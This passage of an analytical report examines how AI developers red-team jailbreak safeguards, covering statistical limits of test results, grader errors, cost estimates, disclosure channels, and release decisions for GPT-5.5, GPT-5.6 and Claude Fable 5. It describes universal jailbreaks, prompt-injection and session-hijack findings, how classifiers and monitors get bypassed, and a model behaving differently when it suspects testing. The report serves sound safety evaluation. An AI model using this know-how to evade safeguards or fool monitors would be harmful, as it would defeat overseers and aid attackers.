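Even this modest bound holds only if the testers are like the attackers and their hours are independent, and neither is true. Attackers outnumber any red team and can use methods that appear after the test has ended. Success also depends on what the attacker knows. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, full knowledge of the MELON defence raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. A red team with inside information may be better than most criminals, which would make the bound too pessimistic, but a company can rarely tell the net effect of these differences. The model may also behave differently under test, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 reasoned more often than an earlier model about whether it was being tested.

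Testers' hours are not independent because a jailbreak often depends on one good idea. Imagine that 20 people did the 1,000 hours of work, 50 hours each, and that each of them either had the right idea or didn't. The sample is then 20 people, not 1,000 hours. If none of the 20 succeeds, up to 14% of similar people might still succeed, because

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

That would be 700 of 5,000 people willing to spend 50 hours. If the 20 testers shared an office and discussed their ideas, the effective sample was smaller than 20.

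The chance of success also changes as people learn. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody succeeded in less than 33 hours. A hundred people working ten hours each would put in 1,000 hours, but probably without any success. Total hours are therefore not enough to judge a search. A report should also state how many people took part, how long the most persistent of them worked, what they knew and what they stood to earn.

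A result of zero in one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests proved little. When Opus 4.5 controlled a computer and reasoned at length, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards. But every 200-attempt rate that Anthropic reports for this test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. An attacker that failed in all 14 could still have a true success rate of up to 19%.

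Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. Three months later, according to VentureBeat, attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, in the same kind of setting succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The model may have been weaker, the attacker stronger, or both, but the earlier zero was a poor guide to what the next attacker would achieve. More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is much better evidence, with an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, but it too applies only to the attacks that Anthropic tried.

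One easy improvement is to also give the same testers a system with a known weakness. If they break it quickly, their failure to break the new system is stronger evidence that the new system is secure. If they can't break it either, the search was too weak to support any conclusion.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another model usually grades them. When successful attacks are rare, small grading errors can greatly distort the count. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A grader that recognises 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will report about 140 successes, of which only 40 are real. A second check of the 140 could remove the false alarms, but it would not recover the 10 harmful answers that the grader missed.

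Franco's study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had this two-stage design. A fast grader flagged apparent successes during the attack. Three models from different companies then judged each one, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two judged it harmful. The June 2026 version reported rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5 under the strongest attack.

In a revised version, Franco replaced the panel of three judges. One of them had accepted 99 to 100% of the flagged answers, so an answer needed the support of only one of the other two. The new panel has five judges, at least four of whom must agree. The rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%, and a quarter of the successes against Opus 4.8 no longer counted, although the models and their answers had not changed.

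The revised study also covers the newer Claude Fable 5.1, and reports what happens under stricter and looser rules. These are the results for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
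| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

If a company had set its pass mark at 5%, Opus 4.8 would fail when four judges had to agree and pass when all five did. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. A company that chose its grading rule after seeing the results could often choose its verdict as well. (Franco also used a newer attacking program against Fable 5.1, so part of its apparent weakness may be due to the attacker.)

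The unanimous figures depend heavily on one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four accepted between 58% and 67%. Franco checked only small samples by hand, so nobody knows which judges were more accurate. He found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark before supplying what the attacker wanted. A grader that read only the opening would have counted these as failed attacks.

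Empty replies also make the results harder to interpret. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew an answer, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from declining to engage. That distinction is useful to an engineer, but a release decision should count an empty reply as a failed attack, because the attacker got nothing. The study does not count false positives, so it does not show how often harmless requests also get empty replies.

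The panel judged whether an answer was harmful, and most of the 7,826 requests were unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The requests range from insults and copyright infringement to ransomware. For the dangers that release gates address, a grader must judge whether instructions would work, and a language model can mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. Nasr and colleagues add that automated graders have the same weaknesses as other models, so an attack can succeed by fooling the grader. If a developer can't avoid grading errors, it can still favor false alarms over missed attacks. Anthropic says that the grader in its browser tests sometimes raises false alarms but almost never misses a successful attack, which makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

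### Hours and dollars

The number of hours experts take to find a universal jailbreak roughly measures how much trouble a company's safeguards cause an attacker, which a success rate does not. The AI Security Institute reports these hours in its Frontier AI Trends Report, and time is the main input to the calculation by Clymer and colleagues.

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak depends on whose hours are counted. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the successful participants averaged about 50 hours each, but all the participants together spent 925 hours for every success. A company worried about one talented criminal should look at the 50-hour figure, while the 925-hour figure is more relevant if the main danger is that a crowd of enthusiasts will find a jailbreak and publish it.

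The result also depends on the skill of the people searching, as FAR.AI's six-hour jailbreak of Claude Opus 4 showed. Few people are that skilled, so an estimate of how long a jailbreak takes may rest on the work of two or three people. A later team with better tools may break the same safeguards several times faster.

FAR.AI has proposed measuring cost in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes its automated toolkit, which combines elements of known jailbreaks into a very large number of attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find such a jailbreak.

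Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. Finding an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one that worked only for hacking cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok. The toolkit's success against the two weaker models is good evidence that it works, so its failure against the two stronger ones is better evidence that they are harder to break than that failure would be alone.

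The comparison between models is more convincing than the dollar figures. FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools, and are not a market price. They assume an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and deliberately left out some attacks.

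The toolkit recombines known elements, so it is closer to a very long fixed list of attacks than to the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Five days after the launch, an article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. This is compatible with the leaderboard result, because the leaderboard covers only what its toolkit can find.

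The amateur in the AI Security Institute's worked example has up to $30,000, and so could afford to spend even $14,000 on finding a jailbreak. Only the first person to find it has to pay that, because others can copy a published jailbreak for free. A cost estimate should therefore be reported with the time the developer takes to discover and fix a published jailbreak.

This study and Franco's both tested Fable 5, and their results seem to conflict because they measured different things. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that would work on most requests in a few very dangerous fields, and found none. Franco counted individual harmful answers across ten categories of harm and obtained hundreds, though on hacking requests his strongest attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. A model can often give harmful answers on minor matters and still be hard to turn into a reliable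 assistant for a weapons project. A company that cites either result has to say whether it claims to prevent individual harmful answers or reliable help with dangerous projects.

### Where to report a jailbreak

After launch, a company may treat a lack of reported jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards work. This evidence is weak if people who find jailbreaks have no practical way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this is often the case. Both have an interest in the matter because Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself.

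In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave say that xAI (now SpaceXAI), Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to describe a method, with no guarantee of a response.

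OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. These terms may keep some skilled people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 but called signing such an agreement "a lot to ask". If a bounty puts off capable attackers, its failure to turn up a jailbreak is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

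Developers also judge for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, usually by criteria they do not publish. They have a reason to judge leniently, because admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They may also have a legal reason to avoid keeping records of known risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that such records could help someone suing the company to prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it has led a company to ignore a report.

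Confidentiality has a purpose, because a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it can help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep prompts and harmful answers secret. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and to inform governments and other affected developers. Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The rapid repairs in Anthropic's own experiments give this reply some support, though deeper flaws can take months to fix.

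Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 in 2026, after the US government intervened over that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other developers, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Anthropic and partner companies also drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, noting that there was no agreed one. A common scale would make it harder for one developer to call a jailbreak minor when another would treat it as an emergency.

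Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish figures on how long repairs take. Software security has had a comparable body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's process but depends on developers choosing to respond.

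## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: released after testers broke the safeguards

When outside testers find a universal jailbreak before launch, the developer has to decide whether to fix it and release the model. OpenAI has faced this decision at least three times, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Each time, the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards, and OpenAI made repairs and released the model.

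### The precedent

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, a threshold that gpt-oss did not reach a few weeks later. According to OpenAI's system card for the agent, the institute found seven universal attacks on the biology safeguards over four rounds of testing and repair. The institute began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system when the agent launched.

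Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also sent in 179 results, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16 results, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the answer. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and judged the agent more resistant than comparable models. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

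OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It argued that finding one would be difficult, that people who tried would risk a ban, and that it could fix any jailbreak that became public. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a single prompt that would get the released agent to answer ten dangerous questions. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's overall approach industry-leading, partly because the company had assumed a High level of danger without definitive evidence.

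Later testing gave the argument some support. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the summer. Getting past the whole system then took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing an attack. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before the attack was ready. This is good evidence about biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model for weeks or months, but an attacker who wants help with hacking may need it for much less time.

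### GPT-5.5 and a repair the institute could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The institute tested both models on a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, a 32-step task that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published a week before the institute's report, gives GPT-5.5's result as one in ten.

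OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber security capability as High, but below Critical, the top level in its policy. In long tests on browsers and other well-defended software, the model found real flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack. The security company Irregular found that it could significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker, and sometimes an expert. The safeguards therefore had to stop the public from using the model's hacking abilities.

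The institute broke the safeguards in six hours of expert work. Its universal jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute for a final check was misconfigured, so the institute could not verify that the updates worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* shows that the final version was still unverified when the institute published its report, a week after the launch.

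OpenAI also had evidence for the repaired safeguards from separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked successive versions. The final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns, which shows that the safeguards could stop attacks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI does not report whether the final configuration also blocked the institute's jailbreak, or how long a skilled team would have needed to find another.

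The institute's six hours would have been a useful baseline for judging the updates. They would have made a real difference if the same team had worked on the repaired version for 60 hours without success, but little if it had found another jailbreak by the end of the day. OpenAI could have found out by fixing the configuration and delaying the launch by a week or two. Its account of the test gives no reason for going ahead sooner.

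The model's own refusals had also become slightly less reliable. On difficult cyber prompts drawn from real traffic, GPT-5.5 complied with OpenAI's safety policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. The classifiers around the model, which OpenAI had just changed, had to catch the additional failures.

### Testing one system and releasing another

Outside testers often test a system that differs from the one the public gets, and the configuration fault was an unusually visible example. This mismatch can happen in several ways.

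Developers keep training the model while testers work. SecureBio assessed the biology skills of two saved versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April, two weeks before launch. These differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. Such a small difference probably has little effect on a capability score.

Repairs are a greater problem for safeguard evaluations. When a red team breaks the safeguards, the developer changes them, so the result no longer describes the system that will be released. The repaired system therefore needs another test. Rerunning the same attack can show whether it still works, but only a new search for attacks can show whether the system is now harder to break.

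Products built around the same model can also differ. While testing ChatGPT agent, the institute found faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. Testers would probably have missed these faults if they had attacked the model and its classifiers separately. One wrong setting can disable a safeguard completely, as Anthropic found when its classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic.

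The product also keeps changing after launch. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of two GPT-5.6 models into ChatGPT, while keeping the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this update, describes the safeguards as the same set as in July and lists no new outside test of them. But OpenAI trains some of its classifiers separately for each model, because they use the model's internal activity as input. If the August models have their own versions of these classifiers, the July attacks do not show how well those versions work.

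A developer could close most of the gap by freezing the whole system about a week before launch and letting outsiders attack that version. After any repair, the test period would have to start again. The delays would be a burden for a company that releases a model every few weeks, and an attacker could still find a new way past the safeguards the day after launch.

Testing a product after release takes fewer resources, but it leaves users exposed until any flaws are fixed. CAISI tested ChatGPT agent this way and found two security flaws that, combined with a trick to hijack the agent, let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. Because CAISI tested the released product, it knew the flaws were present in the system people were using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

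### What the testers found in GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 comes in three models, Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology and cyber security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave access to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. It released the models to the public on 9 July.

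OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes what the safeguards must prevent. In biology, OpenAI mainly expects attackers to ask many questions over a long period, because making a weapon requires repeated, specific help when experiments fail. In cyber security, OpenAI focuses on three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks. It also wants to stop less skilled attackers from using the model against many poorly defended targets.

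The models have several layers of safeguards, and OpenAI published measurements for some of them:

| Safeguard | How it works | OpenAI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines dangerous requests | Sol complied with policy on 98.1% of difficult cyber prompts from real traffic (GPT-5.5: 92.8%), and answered safely on 94.3% of severe biology prompts (GPT-5.5: 95.8%) |
| Activation classifiers, on Sol and Terra | They read the model's internal activity and pause a suspicious answer while another system checks it | No separate figure |
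| Topic classifier and reasoning monitor | The classifier picks out sensitive conversations, and the monitor judges each one and blocks dangerous answers | Together they caught 94.8% of difficult test cases in biology and 80.6% in cyber security |
| Account review | Software and sometimes staff examine suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can restrict or ban | No figure |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get help that the public versions refuse | No figure |

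OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after repairs on none.

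The final result of zero shows only that the repair worked against that attack. Chip hours are also a poor measure of how thorough the search was, because a program may spend most of them on variations of the same few ideas.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, neither of which a real attacker could do. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

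The institute had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to launch. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as searching for software flaws and building attacks on them. Testers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more red-teaming to turn up similar ones.

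The institute's finding undermines a central part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. A skilled team with inside information did not need that much. People without that information would probably take longer, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference. The card does not give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or the time each one took, so readers cannot tell whether the later rounds were harder. A steady rise from two hours to 20 in the time needed to find a jailbreak would have supported OpenAI's decision much better than the statement that it had worked on the reported cases.

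### Ten times more blocking

OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. This is a large change for users, but the figure does not measure how hard the safeguards are to break.

Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests in every million and the new ones block 1,000. The extra 900 could be mostly attacks, or mostly legitimate requests from security staff that look like attacks. OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the cyber safeguards and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. It also reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The increase therefore probably comes more from broader checks and prohibitions than from more accurate monitoring.

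Blocking more requests can still be the right choice after a failed test, because it leaves attackers fewer ways to get through. To reduce the effect on harmless users, OpenAI lets blocked users of ChatGPT and Codex retry their request on a less capable model. Harmless users then get some help, and attackers get help only from a weaker system. But the institute's jailbreaks were universal, and a universal jailbreak can also get past a stricter filter.

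### Does every step need a new jailbreak?

OpenAI's main argument for release is that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and an attacker who gets past one barrier should fail at another. In cyber security, the model has to work through dozens or hundreds of turns to be of much use. If each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow very quickly.

The monitor's results show how powerful this effect could be. It missed 19.4% of the difficult cyber cases in OpenAI's test. If an attack needed ten turns and the monitor had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each one, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be

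$$0.194^{10} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 13 million. A monitor that misses one dangerous case in five would be almost perfect against a long attack.

This calculation assumes that each turn gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the attack, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak gets past the monitor on the first turn, it will probably do so on the tenth. Suppose that one attacker in a thousand has a jailbreak that always works. The average chance of success is then about one in a thousand, more than ten thousand times higher than before, and making the monitor better at catching ordinary attempts would hardly change it. The institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, so having many turns gave little protection against them.

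An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to reach the target and avoid its defenders, and would need considerable skill and money to cause any of the three catastrophes in OpenAI's plan. The models' own limits are another barrier. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI reports in its launch post for GPT-5.6 that Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete, working attack.

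These limits are the best argument for the release, because they would still apply if every safeguard failed. They protect banks and browser makers more than they protect a small company with old software. OpenAI reports significant gains in finding and exploiting flaws in software that is not well defended, possibly at scale. It also concedes in the launch post that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

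The argument is stronger for biology, because an attacker has to do physical work over weeks or months and return to the model when something goes wrong, and because the monitor catches more of the test cases. In its account of the institute's work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions universal jailbreaks only for hacking. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI does not say how much effort, if any, the institute put into biology.

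### Do bans stop people who persist?

OpenAI also relies on catching attackers while they look for a jailbreak. It tested this with ChatGPT agent by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in those two days was placed in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. These bans and the many flags set off by the institute's later attacks are evidence that OpenAI can notice persistent attackers.

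Both pieces of evidence date from 2025 and concern biology. Few ordinary users ask repeatedly about weaponising a virus, so someone who does stands out. Questions about hacking stand out less, because thousands of professionals look for software flaws for a living and write code to prove they are real. OpenAI calls account bans a "coarse tool" for this reason. A cautious reviewer would need more evidence to ban a security researcher than to ban an amateur asking about anthrax.

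An attacker who finds a jailbreak quickly may also set off few flags. The institute often found one for GPT-5.6 within hours, and OpenAI does not report how many flags its testers set off or whether bans would have stopped them. Someone who copies a jailbreak sets off even fewer flags, because they don't have to search for one. Bans may therefore work better against people who discover jailbreaks than against people who copy them.

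OpenAI also has a less direct view of people who reach its models through another company's product. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but the cards describe this as optional. A later version of the GPT-5.5 card adds that OpenAI was working with customers who handle a lot of security-related traffic. Some of them keep content that the classifiers flag as severe so that OpenAI can investigate it, while others share information about threats. These arrangements should help, but they also suggest that OpenAI could not fully see some traffic before.

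### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

OpenAI's third reason is that broad access helps people protect their systems. Its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Companies can use the model to fix their software before attackers have tools that can fully exploit the flaws. OpenAI warns that this opportunity may narrow as models improve.

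The benefit is plausible, especially for small firms and volunteer programmers who cannot afford a security team. But help with finding flaws is also useful to attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. Defenders then have to write a fix and get people to install it, which may take months, while an attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated.

Defenders can often get the most sensitive help without a fully public release. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI checks the identity of security workers and gives them a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a specialised model for a limited group two weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Helping defenders is therefore a stronger argument for trusted access than for giving everyone a model with breakable safeguards. The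 public version still has some value for defenders who never apply to the programme, but less when OpenAI blocks ten times as much.

Anthropic had given defenders a head start by restricting Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was eroding this advantage faster than expected. OpenAI's safeguards limited the loss, since the public could not simply ask GPT-5.5 for everything the institute's testers got from it. The extent depends on how well the same repair worked, which has not been verified.

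### Should the company decide alone?

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim criticizes OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5. He argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, because the institute had broken the safeguards and could not check the repair. He accepts that the new safeguards might hold and that monitoring and bans add protection. But he objects that a private company was "grading its own homework" when models posed real risks to national security, and that it had no obligation to listen to the testers. He makes the same criticism of Anthropic and every other leading developer.

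One reply is that voluntary testing worked reasonably well. OpenAI gave the institute access, changed its safeguards in response and published the embarrassing results in its own system cards. A company that feared losing control of its launch date might show testers less. This is a fair argument for cooperation, but it does not answer Hashim, because OpenAI could publish the failure and launch anyway.

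Another reply is that a rule that forbade any universal jailbreak would stop nearly all releases of powerful models, since the institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. An outside body would have to decide how easy and how harmful a jailbreak must be before a company has to delay release. Hashim does not say who should make that decision or by what test. For GPT-5.5, even a modest rule would have made a difference, such as a regulator requiring that the institute get a working copy of the final version before launch.

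Based on the same tests, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to hold Mythos back, since a similar model was already public. The institute's results do not support this. They show that the two models had similar abilities and that testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards. The institute did not measure what people did with GPT-5.5 after its public release, which is what determines whether the release was safe.

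By July, OpenAI no longer decided on releases entirely alone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a US government decision to restrict access. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cyber security policy, OpenAI told the government who its early partners were, and the government cleared a wider release on 8 July. The system card with the institute's findings came out a day later. Government approval met Hashim's demand that someone outside the company have a say, but it did not make the safeguards harder to break. On launch day, the institute still expected to find more jailbreaks.

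### Testing after launch

OpenAI presents the release as one stage of a continuing test. It promised to run automated red-teaming throughout the life of GPT-5.6, keep a team ready to respond to new jailbreaks, and continue working with outside testers. This work matters more than usual for a model that testers can break within hours, because the company has to find and repair jailbreaks faster than attackers can use them.

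Some of the later work addresses other dangers. On 3 August OpenAI added a passage about GPT-Red to the web version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI trains GPT-Red to attack other models, and it improves by practising against them. It is currently strongest at prompt injection. Progress on prompt injection may protect users from criminals, but it is weak evidence about whether a criminal using the model can get help with hacking.

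Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and covered only the desktop version of Codex. The bounty was for biology, so it could not show whether the cyber safeguards the institute had broken worked after they were repaired.

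As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outsider using a jailbroken GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 in a serious attack. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because hacking victims can rarely tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one, and neither system card says how many accounts OpenAI has banned for attempted misuse.

OpenAI also does not say, in its account of its safeguards, what discovery after launch would make it restrict or withdraw GPT-5.6. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers set that limit, and a deadline for repairs, before release. OpenAI could do the same by publishing how long it takes to fix a reported jailbreak and by having the institute repeat its timed attack on the live system every few months. If finding a new jailbreak still took a few hours, OpenAI would have to defend the release by pointing to the model's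 limited abilities and the company's system of bans.

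## Claude Fable 5: passed before launch, then withdrawn by government order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite jailbreaks found in testing. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it launched, but on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the order, the repair that followed and the model's return on 1 July.

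The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a withdrawal, no developer could keep a new model on sale. There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

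### One model in two forms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the launch explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had already shared Mythos Preview with people who defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its new classifiers screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on rival frontier models.

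When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request and gives a reason by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The hacking tests support this. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 88.4% of 250 trials on part of the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but did not finish a similar attack on a network with some basic defences or one on an industrial control system.

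Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, which covers models that still need human help to carry out large operations. It says it added the new safeguards because the model had done so well in the tests. The safeguards against hacking use the design that Cunningham and colleagues developed to guard against questions about weapons, a low-compute probe backed by a full classifier.

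Anthropic argued that Fable 5 could be released because its classifiers would limit the public to roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. On one benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some of the work by then. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also fails if an attacker gets past the classifiers.

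### The safety margin and its cost

Most requests about computer security could come from an attacker or a defender. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
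| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, responding to an attack | Allow |

The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution, and Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly further than the classifiers allow may reach only material that is probably harmless.

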